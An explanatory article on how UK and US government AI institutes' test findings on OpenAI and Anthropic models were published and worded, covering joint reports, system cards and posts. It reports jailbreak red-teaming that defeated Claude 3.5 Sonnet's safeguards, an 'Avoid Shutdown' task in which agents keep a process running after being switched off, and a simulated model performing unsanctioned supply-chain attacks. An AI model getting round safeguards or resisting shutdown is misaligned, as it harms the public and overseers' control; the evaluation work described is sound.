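# How UK and US government test findings on OpenAI and Anthropic models reached the public, and who controlled the wording

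## The two institutes, their agreements and the routes to publication

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They look for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer network, and for gaps in the protections meant to prevent such harm. Since 2024 both have tested models from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both companies take part voluntarily.

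In late 2024 the institutes published two long reports under their own names, but in September 2025 the main account of their work on safeguards came from blog posts by the companies whose models they had tested. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers had complained that most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results. Government testing lets the government verify them, but whether anyone else can depends on what is published and who writes it.

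### The British institute

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government announced in April 2023. The prime minister announced the new institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the then technology secretary to a House of Lords committee chair. The government published the institute's remit on 2 November, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until the summer of 2026, when the prime minister divided that department's work among others. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of July 2026.

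The UK institute's founding paper set three tasks: evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. It also said that the institute is "not a regulator", takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and sets no pass mark in its evaluations. The leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and the UK government wrote that it would "seek" the same for the institute. No AI statute required companies to give access, so a developer that refused would have broken only a pledge. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair, Ian Hogarth, noted that Britain had not yet introduced new legislation.

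On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The accompanying government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, centred the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a criminal misuse team shared with the Home Office. It also stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A year earlier the institute had showcased its work on bias, including an experiment in which a language model gave career advice to an imaginary teenager who liked French and history (AI Safety Institute, 2024). The model suggested "diplomat" 93% of the time when the teenager's parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less affluent.

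Kyle maintained that the work of the institute "won't change". This seems about right for the tests of dangerous abilities, since chemical, biological and cyber misuse had been priorities from the start. Even the criminal misuse team had a forerunner. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* mentioned that the institute's societal impacts team was already looking at crime. Despite the narrower name, Kyle also kept risks that come from the models themselves within the institute's mission, in a written statement that ministers made to both Houses ten days after Munich (the Lords text is the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

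On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on public services and economic growth. It came from a different unit, Sovereign AI, and was not a testing agreement.

### The American institute

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) the same autumn, after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. The institute's original task was to advance the science of AI safety, address the risks of advanced systems, and develop tests and guidelines.

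On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that US AISI would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) uses the word "safety" only in the old name. CAISI was to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess the AI systems of adversary countries, and represent American interests against what the department called burdensome foreign regulation. None of the six tasks listed in the statement mentions publishing test findings. The British founding paper, by contrast, includes the public among those with whom the institute will "appropriately share its findings".

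People disagreed at once about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, an opinion piece from Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie has been more accurate about testing so far. CAISI kept evaluating models, and *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, May 2026) reported that it was expanding its agreements with companies. Carvao's concern about public accountability has proved better founded than the rest of the argument.

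By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The mission list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is almost word for word the one from 2025, and the agreements are still voluntary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. The centre had lost two directors within months and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

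### The agreements of 2024

The two institutes agreed to work together before the American one had any agreement with a developer. On 1 April 2024 Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the UK government's official summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, explore exchanges of staff, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They would also share information across all their activities, "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The reference to contracts means that if a developer's contract with one institute restricts what it may pass on, the partnership does not override the restriction.

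UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its US counterpart, according to Anthropic's launch post, as reported in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. The US institute therefore had findings on an Anthropic model two months before it announced an agreement with the company.

That agreement, and a matching one with OpenAI, became public on 29 August 2024. In NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agency described a separate memorandum with each company, and its description comes to three undertakings:

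- US AISI would receive access to each company's major new models, both before and after public release.
- The institute and the company would do joint research on how to evaluate abilities and risks, and on how to reduce the risks.
- US AISI planned to give each company feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with UK AISI.

The memoranda went further than the general safety commitments that 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had already made to the Biden administration, because they gave government staff access to the models. NIST did not say in its press release about the memoranda whether test results would become public.

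The UK began with a looser arrangement. At Bletchley Park, leading companies including OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed with a group of governments to collaborate on testing. Within months, UK AISI began testing models before their release.

### From a test to a public statement

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its public release, as in the June 2024 test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access. The developer also chooses the launch date, which determines how long the testers have. UK AISI called tight timelines a key challenge, "particularly pre-deployment", and in October 2024 it was trying out a tiered system to deal with them. Light, automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, staff move to one or two weeks of more manual work, and then to expert studies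 that can last several weeks.

The tests come in two broad kinds. Capability tests, the first kind, measure what a model can do. The simplest is a set of questions. UK AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Other capability tests use agents, which are models given tools to carry out a task over many steps. An agent might have to break into a practice computer and find a hidden string of text, called a "flag", which proves that it got in.

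Models do not give the same answer every time, so testers repeat each task and have to choose how to count the results. Pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten tries succeeds. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding the flag on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%, so the same model has about an 89% chance of solving the task under Pass@10.

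Safeguard tests check how well a model's safeguards work. These are the training, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop the model from helping with harm. One common filter is a classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs. It might read every question about viruses and block those about making one more contagious. Red-teaming is attacking such a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Red-teamers usually look for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse, for example by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. A jailbreak that works across many forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak, and it is much more dangerous because the attacker doesn't have to start again for each question. In early work with the company Faculty AI, AI Safety Institute staff found that basic prompting broke one model's safeguards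 immediately and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours.

Next, the results go to the developer. Hearing early lets it fix a vulnerability before criminals learn of it. UK AISI does not guarantee that this feedback is accurate, and it keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can prepare a model for the test. The developer may therefore learn that its model did badly at something without learning exactly how the institute measured it.

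Someone then decides whether to publish the results, and how much of them. UK AISI's policy of February 2024 was to publish "a select portion" of its results and withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The policy leaves a lot of discretion and does not specify who judges what counts as proprietary. Finally, someone writes the text. The writer chooses whether to report the 20% or the 89%, whether to mention how many hours or weeks a jailbreak took to find, and whether the headline is about the vulnerability or the fix.

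Findings on OpenAI and Anthropic models have come out by four routes. The institutes can publish a full technical report, as they did jointly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December 2024. A developer can include a passage in its system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The passage might be one sentence saying that UK AISI tried to jailbreak the model before launch. A developer can also write a blog post, as both companies did on 12 September 2025 about the institutes' testing of their safeguards. Finally, an institute can post a notice. UK AISI posted one about the same safeguard testing, listed under 13 September on its *Updates on AISI's work* page, in which it promised insights into "ongoing voluntary collaborations" and referred readers to the companies' posts.

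The remaining route is a post that an institute writes itself, shorter than a technical report and often about a single finding. UK AISI has used this route often in 2026, naming the models. Its titles can be blunt. On 28 September 2026 it published "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", about an OpenAI model. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that other people rely on.

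## The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

When Anthropic released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, its documentation mentioned UK AISI's testing only briefly, so outsiders had to guess at the rest. In a forum post that day titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Stein-Perlman (2024) supposed that the institute had only "maximally shallow access", reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper.

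Much more was public by the end of 2024. In November US AISI and UK AISI published a 47-page technical report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published 34 pages on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). These remain the fullest accounts of American models that the two institutes have published together. UK AISI's posts up to late October 2026 list no later joint report on an American model. The two institutes also tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B that autumn with SG AISI, their counterpart in Singapore. That exercise was mainly practice in running a test together, and the three institutes accepted that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

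The reports are described as joint, but each institute ran its own tests. They helped each other with methods and interpretation, then labelled the findings as American or British. MLex put the word "joint" in quotation marks in the headline of its regulatory news story from the day the Sonnet report came out, *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

### From limited access to publication

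Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on it four weeks later, on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their report on 18 December. Both times they had given the developer their initial findings before the release, but the public learned of them after the model was already in use. The institutes did not report what, if anything, either company changed in response.

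The institutes said they had a limited period of access for testing but did not say how long it was. Staff first ran the tests on a set of practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults in their own set-up that made the model seem weaker than it was. They fixed the prompts and the software, then ran the full tests. With o1, some faults remained, so staff went back to the practice tasks, made more fixes and ran everything again.

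Most of the tests used the models as agents. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a proposed action, such as a computer command. The software carried out the action inside an isolated virtual environment, added the result to the record and sent the updated record back. This repeated until the model solved the task or ran out of steps.

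The institutes put several models that were already public through the same tests. Their reasoning was that a new model's likely impact depends partly on what people can already do with existing ones. Here are the main scores, each beside the best score among the comparison models in the same report:

| Test | Sonnet (November) | Best comparison | o1 (December) | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
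| US cyber tasks (Cybench), solved in ten tries | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK cyber tasks, non-expert level, ten tries | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK cyber tasks, apprentice level, ten tries | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US machine learning tasks (MLAgentBench), average score | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK machine learning | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
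| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

US AISI and UK AISI also wrote a much shorter public summary of each report, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Both summaries are on NIST's website, and UK AISI cross-posted them. Most readers probably learned of the findings from these summaries, which leave out some important things in the reports.

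### Cyber tasks

US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions. Each model had ten tries at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per try. Sonnet solved 13 challenges at least once, and the best comparison model solved 14. A month later, o1 solved 18, while the best comparison model solved 14.

US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three more, all in cryptography. It solved one of those three on every try, another on three tries out of ten and the last only once. Cybench lists how long the fastest human team took on each of its 40 challenges. No model in either report solved any of the 16 that took longer than 75 minutes, the longest of which took nearly 25 hours.

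Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model might be able to do in real operations. The report does not include those opinions.

UK AISI had 47 challenges of its own, 15 from a public competition and 32 developed privately. A model is less likely to have seen the answers to private challenges in training. Experts rated each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. A few challenges were at the higher practitioner and expert levels, and none were at the level of a nation state. The assessment left out three of the nine areas of cyber skill that the institute had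 identified: social engineering, writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical infrastructure.

Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert challenges, compared with 82% for the June version and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 14 apprentice challenges it solved 36% against 29%, or five challenges against four. The apprentice result is the only British cyber result in the US AISI and UK AISI summary.

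The institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For five successes in 14 tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so a seven-point gap is very weak evidence of a real difference. The summary includes a general warning that small differences may fall within the margin of error, but someone who read only the summary could not know that this gap was a single task.

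On the non-expert challenges, o1 scored 79% and Sonnet scored 90%. o1's apprentice score is uncertain, because US AISI and UK AISI gave it as 46% in their opening list of findings and as 36% in the results section. The public summary also gives 36%, but that does not match a whole number of the report's 13 apprentice challenges, since five out of 13 would be 38%. On any of these figures, o1 did no better than Sonnet, which scored 46%.

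UK AISI also had people help Sonnet with tasks it had failed on its own, to see how much help it needed. In one challenge with three weaknesses to exploit, Sonnet consistently found two, but even with hints it could not exploit the cryptographic weakness at the core of the task. In another, staff gave it the correct strategy and the skeleton of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. These results are more useful than a pass rate for judging whether a model would help a beginner.

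There are no such results for o1. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the ceiling of the model's abilities because of time constraints and other limits of the exercise. It did report that the earlier o1-preview model could warn a user that a suggested technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid them. The institute thought o1 would probably do the same.

### Biology

US AISI tested both models on LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Its creators had also given the questions to PhD-level experts, whose scores provide a human baseline. US AISI used five of the eight question sets: DNA and protein sequences, cloning, laboratory protocols, scientific figures, and tables. It gave the models programming tools for biology on the sequence and cloning questions because the human experts had also had tools.

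Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on sequences. o1's results were similar, except that it did slightly worse than the experts on sequences. US AISI also scored o1 on its most frequent answer over 20 attempts at each cloning question, and o1 then matched the experts.

For the o1 report, US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer options to test whether the models had been choosing answers by elimination. Scores were generally lower, which suggests the options had helped. However, many of o1's wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 where the answer key had 379.

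None of these questions were about weapons. In the Sonnet report, US AISI stated that it had looked only at practical research tasks, not at knowledge of biological weapons. In the o1 report, it wrote that it was still uncertain how the model's biology abilities would translate into real-world risk.

UK AISI also tested biology, but in both reports it wrote only that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". It gave no reason. National security is an obvious possibility, and the institute's policy allows it to withhold results on that ground. It had published other work on biology. In May 2024 it released a snapshot of results, including chemical and biological abilities, for what it described as four large language models from major companies. Between the two joint reports it also published a method for evaluating models as scientific assistants. But it withheld the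 biology results for Sonnet and o1, which it had named. As a result, neither government told the public whether either model could help someone make a biological weapon, although testing for that risk was one of the main reasons for having the institutes.

### Software and AI development

The institutes tested programming partly because a model that can help build other AI systems could help build a dangerous one. US AISI used MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve a machine learning system, for instance one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. The score puts each result on a scale between a simple baseline and the best human entry:

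score = (agent's result − baseline) / (best human result − baseline)

Suppose the baseline system identifies 60% of the animals correctly and the best human entry identifies 90%. An agent that identifies 75% is halfway between them, so it scores 50%.

Sonnet averaged 57% on this scale, against 48% for the best comparison model, although US AISI found that its improvement over the June version was not statistically significant. o1 averaged 48%, against 49% for the best of the others. If only the best of ten attempts at each task is counted, o1 comes first with 81%, ahead of o1-preview with 78% and Sonnet with 73%, though these gaps are also small compared with the uncertainty.

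Comparing scores across the two reports is risky, because Sonnet appears in both and its scores changed. Its MLAgentBench average was 57% in November and 49% in December, after US AISI raised the number of attempts per task from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100. o1 scored 48%, almost the same as Sonnet when tested in the same way, but anyone who compared it with Sonnet's November score would conclude that o1 was clearly worse. On the British apprentice challenges, Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 46%, while the number of challenges fell from 14 to 13.

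UK AISI's own tasks ranged from web research to repairing broken servers. On software engineering, o1 scored 50% against Sonnet's 67%, and on general reasoning it did about as well as the best model. The version of o1 that the institutes tested was bad at calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. On tasks that require the agent to notice a faulty tool and correct for it, o1 succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. The tool problems probably contributed to this drop, although UK AISI did not explain it.

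Another group of tasks, which UK AISI called "Avoid Shutdown", is relevant to concerns about losing control of AI systems. The agent must keep a program writing a particular value to a file after the agent itself has been switched off, while an adversary tries to stop it. On a single try, o1 succeeded 11% of the time and Sonnet 21%. These figures are in the December report's table of results, among the tasks that would take a human expert less than an hour, but the public summary does not mention the task.

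### Safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The safeguard tests gave the clearest results in either report. UK AISI had already developed an attack on the June version of Sonnet, based on a publicly known strategy, and used it unchanged on the upgraded model. The requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful questions, and covered illegal activities, cybercrime, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs. The model complied 77.8% of the time on a single try, and it complied at least once in five tries with 97.8% of the requests.

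The institute also used 46 requests from a private collection about crime that it had written in consultation with the Home Office. Sonnet complied 71.8% of the time on a single try, and it complied with 85.3% of the requests at least once in five tries.

Some jailbreaks make a model less capable, so that it agrees to help but gives useless answers. To check for this, UK AISI applied the attack to harmless graduate-level science questions. Sonnet got 60.6% of them right without the attack and 60.1% with it, so the attack barely reduced its capability.

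A different attack targeted Sonnet working as an agent with simulated tools and malicious tasks. The attack raised the share of tasks the model complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%. UK AISI's score for how well the agent did the harmful work rose from 5.8% to 70.6%.

The upgrade had made the safeguards stronger against two attacks and weaker against another. The attack that worked on 77.8% of single tries against the upgraded model had worked on 98.7% against the June version. The single-try success rate of another known attack rose from 25.0% to 35.7%. A third attack, given 20 tries, got the upgraded model to comply with 19% of requests, down from 53% for the June version. UK AISI described that last result as exploratory.

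US AISI tried four attacks, including the British one, and had a language model grade each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of the answers got a 1. Under each attack, at least half got a 4 or a 5. Staff graded 50 answers by hand for comparison, and the model matched their grade on 32 and was within one point on 47. The grader was fairly rough but good enough here, because the difference between a 1 and a 4 is much larger than its usual error.

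According to the appendix, US AISI graded the answers with a non-public version of Sonnet that does not refuse harmful requests, so that the grader would not refuse to read the worst answers. This suggests deeper access than Stein-Perlman had inferred for UK AISI in June.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. Both institutes added that their findings were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems, but they did not run these safeguard tests on any other company's model. Their only comparison was with the June version of Sonnet, so the report doesn't show whether Anthropic's safeguards were stronger or weaker than OpenAI's.

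The public summary leaves out the percentages and the judgement about determined actors, although it gives figures for cyber and software. The wording is still fairly blunt, with US AISI and UK AISI writing that the safeguards "can be routinely circumvented". They specified that this applied to the version they had tested, and noted that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. The tests were limited to whether the model refuses, and did not cover whether Anthropic would notice an attacker and close the account.

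### What the o1 report lacks

The December report on o1 has no safeguards section. Its introduction lists three domains, where the Sonnet report had four, and does not explain the change. The reason may partly be that the version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested "did not have ..." planned for the public version. Jailbreaking a model with unfinished safeguards would reveal little about the finished product. This is a guess, though, and the institutes could have explained the omission in a sentence.

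*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) makes a good case for testing models without their safeguards. Attackers can get around safeguards, so a test without them gives an estimate of the harm someone could do with unrestricted access. The paper argues that policymakers need both this test and one run with the safeguards in place, because neither is enough alone.

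The version of o1 that the institutes tested lacked the full set of mitigations, which suggests that it had some, but the institutes did not list them. If those mitigations made o1 refuse or only partly complete some tasks, its scores would understate what it could do without safeguards. The report also contains nothing on how well the finished safeguards worked.

In the public summary, US AISI and UK AISI repeated the warning about tool problems almost word for word but left out the missing mitigations. They concluded overall that o1 "largely demonstrated performance on par" with the comparison models, except in cryptography. This describes the scores accurately, but it would have been more useful if the institutes had added that the version on sale had different safeguards, which they had not tested.

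### The disclaimers and what readers did with the reports

Both reports begin with a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". This is because the institutes had measured a few kinds of ability, and in one case refusals, on a pre-release version over a short period. Whether a release is safe also depends on things they did not examine, such as who can use the model and how closely the developer watches for abuse. UK AISI had said from the start that it would not set a pass mark. Raconteur, a British business publication, reported some outsiders' view that such tests can't show a model to be safe or unsafe, because institutes around the world use different methods.

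In a second disclaimer, the institutes wrote that their comparisons between models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities", yet nearly all their headline findings are comparisons. The warning was justified. In the Sonnet tests they had tuned their agents to work well with Sonnet, which could put the other models at a disadvantage, and they had not adjusted for the models' different running costs. Sonnet's own scores also changed between November and December. But readers have little else to judge most of the results against, and neither institute stated what score would have worried it.

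Despite the disclaimers, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drew its own conclusions from the Sonnet report. The report had found that with the right tools the model could match or beat experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, and that public jailbreaks defeated its safeguards in most cases. The group called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". It argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall, and the company would have to delay its next version and reinvest in safety. It also pointed out that many people consider Anthropic more careful than its competitors, so other companies' models might be worse. It said Congress should at least authorise US AISI formally.

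The part of this argument about refusals is well supported. Anthropic had built Sonnet to refuse certain requests, and the institutes used simple, known methods to get it to answer them. The biological part is weaker because the result came from multiple-choice questions in one of five sets, Sonnet was only slightly ahead of the experts, and US AISI had stated that it had not tested for help with weapons. The recall comparison also assumes a pass-or-fail standard, which the institutes had been careful not to set.

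Still, the criticism would have been impossible in June, when only Anthropic's brief mention was public. The Center for AI Policy quoted none of the percentages. Its sentence about jailbreaks repeats the public summary's phrase that the model "provided answers that should have been prevented". It also used a warning that appears in the full report but not in the summary, that real users would probably find further ways around the safeguards.

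That warning matters for how to read the word "preliminary", which the institutes used for both sets of findings. The word is less of a reason to discount the results than it sounds, because most of the limits the institutes described would make a model look less capable, or its safeguards stronger, than it really was. They had little time, they spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, and they did not tune their attacks to the upgraded Sonnet. It therefore makes sense to treat the 97.8% as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve. The institutes came close to saying this when they wrote that their results might understate the models' abilities. In the summaries, they wrote only that more time and resources "could expand the scope of findings", without saying in which direction the results might change.

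The hedging limited the reports' use, though more for some results than others. A cautious reader should have ignored most of the small differences between models in cyber and software tasks anyway. The evidence on safeguards was strong enough to support a firm statement, and UK AISI made one in the full report. The lack of any threshold was a bigger obstacle, because a critic could cite the same page to call the results a failed safety test that a developer could cite to call them normal for the industry.

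In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published another joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Chinese model made by Moonshot AI. It came out a week after the model's release and before the date by which Moonshot planned to make it available for download. In one test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and a second Chinese model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11. The American models averaged 28.5 steps with their system-level safeguards switched off. The institutes named both Chinese models but referred to the American ones only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

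## What system cards said about the institutes' tests

On the day a model came out, the public could look for the institutes' findings only in the developer's own documents. These were usually a launch post for customers and a system card, which can run to nearly two hundred pages. In 2024 and early 2025, these documents mentioned the institutes in a sentence or two and included none of their results. Some cards from 2026 have pages of results, but the detail varies a lot, even within a single card.

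### The early mentions

Anthropic set the pattern in its launch post for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 21 June 2024. It said that UK AISI had tested the model and shared the results with US AISI, but not what UK AISI had tested or found. In the next paragraph, Anthropic described how it had used feedback from experts at Thorn, a child-safety organisation, to update its classifiers. It didn't say whether UK AISI's tests had led to any changes.

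Even so, this was more than companies usually disclosed. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called it "a rare move". Hersey understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the institute models, and reported that the institute would publish part of its results at some point. In late August, the government-technology news site MeriTalk still quoted Anthropic's June statement as its example of the two institutes working together.

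Anthropic's model card for the June release added that UK AISI had tested a "near-final" model. Stein-Perlman guessed from this card that the institute's access had been shallow, pointing out that Anthropic described its techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had written that its outside testers could turn safety filters down or off. The guess was reasonable given how little the card disclosed, and Anthropic could have confirmed or corrected it with a few words about access.

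When Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, it again gave the institutes one sentence. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) says only that both had jointly tested the model before deployment. The *Model Card Addendum*, the technical document for the same release, includes the sentence twice. It does not name the domains the institutes tested, and its references for them link only to their home pages.

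The joint report later showed what the addendum had left out. Anthropic had received the institutes' findings before the release, as NIST noted, so it probably knew that a simple attack got answers to most harmful requests. The addendum reports Anthropic's own milder test, which used toxic conversations from real chatbot users. The upgraded model correctly refused 89.2% of them, down from 96.4% for the June version. A reader in October would have concluded only that refusals had slipped a little. Anthropic may have left out the institutes' results because the institutes had not finished writing them up. That would be a fair reason, but Anthropic did not mention that a report was coming.

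OpenAI (2024) was more open about leaving out the institutes' tests. In its o1 system card of 5 December, it wrote that both institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" and that these evaluations were "not included in this report". In the same section, it promised detailed results from its own campaign with outside red-teamers.

OpenAI's sentence also closely resembles one Anthropic published six weeks earlier. Both companies wrote that the testing was "part of our continued effort to partner with external experts". OpenAI's card and Anthropic's launch post both call the British body the "UK Safety Institute", omitting "AI" from its name. The shared error is probably not a coincidence, but the two documents don't show whether OpenAI adapted Anthropic's post or both companies used wording supplied by someone else, perhaps one of the institutes.

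The Claude Opus 4 card of May 2025 repeats the phrase about external experts and mentions the institutes on the second-last page of the main text. This time Anthropic named the domains, which were cybersecurity, autonomous capabilities, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), but it still gave no results. It said the institutes would receive a "minimally redacted" copy of its own capabilities report, so they would see far more of Anthropic's findings than the public would see of theirs. On the same page, Anthropic reported its own score on Cybench, the public hacking challenges that US AISI had used in 2024. Opus 4 solved 22 of the 39 challenges that Anthropic ran. The card does not include a US AISI score on Cybench, if there was one, and the institutes did not publish a joint report on the model afterwards.

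### Fuller accounts in 2026

OpenAI's cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, from the summer of 2025, covered the institutes' tests of safeguards. The 2026 cards covered the institutes' work at greater length and on more subjects. In February Anthropic included a subsection of less than a page, called "ASL-4 red teaming with the CAISI", among the biology results for Claude Opus 4.6. ASL-4 is a high tier on Anthropic's scale of AI Safety Levels. In July OpenAI gave UK AISI two sections of its GPT-5.6 card, one on alignment (whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) and one on monitorability (how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning).

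OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) summarizes tests by both institutes, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reprints UK AISI's findings word for word. The table compares both cards with the earlier documents.

| Release document | Institute | Domains named | Figures | Findings or judgement attributed to the institute | Institute document cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet post, June 2024 | UK AISI tested, US AISI received results | None | No | No | None |
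| Upgraded Sonnet post and addendum, October 2024 | Both | None | No | No | Home pages |
| o1 card, December 2024 | Both | None | No | No | None |
| Claude Opus 4 card, May 2025 | Both | CBRN, cyber, autonomy | No | No | Home pages |
| GPT-5.5 card, April 2026 | CAISI | Biology, cyber | No | Yes, briefly | None |
| GPT-5.5 card, April 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber, safeguards | Yes | Yes, with caveats | None |
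| Claude Opus 5 card, July 2026 | UK AISI | Cyber, alignment | Yes | Yes, in its own words | Home page and a research paper |

None of these documents cites an institute's report on the model it covers. When the October and December 2024 models were released, the institutes had not yet published any reports on them to cite.

### Three outside testers in the GPT-5.5 card

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. For the cyber tests, it gave both institutes a version of the model representative of the one it would launch and another that refused fewer requests. Its published accounts of the two institutes' findings differ greatly.

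OpenAI wrote that in CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 had outperformed previous GPT models on a set of hacking challenges and a benchmark for discovering vulnerabilities. It didn't name the challenges or the benchmark, or give any scores or the number of tasks. CAISI's experts had also probed the model themselves, on tasks that included finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and choosing targets. They had observed "a marginal increase in capabilities" over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming.

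The word "marginal" is hard to interpret. It applies only to the experts' probing, and the comparison is between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex rather than the newer GPT-5.4. That choice may be fair, since GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's own simulated networks and GPT-5.4 completed 11, arguably making the older model the tougher comparison. But GPT-5.5 completed 14, and other tests in the card show large gains. A reader can't tell what tasks the experts set, how much improvement they would have considered more than marginal, or whether they or OpenAI chose the word.

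The passage on CAISI's biology tests is just as short. With other parts of the US government, CAISI examined whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. Its tests "did not indicate a broad increase" in such abilities over a version of GPT-5 without the usual refusals. The abilities could still have increased in particular areas, and OpenAI did not say whether CAISI had found any such increases. Still, this is slightly more than the public learned about biological weapons risks from the joint reports of 2024.

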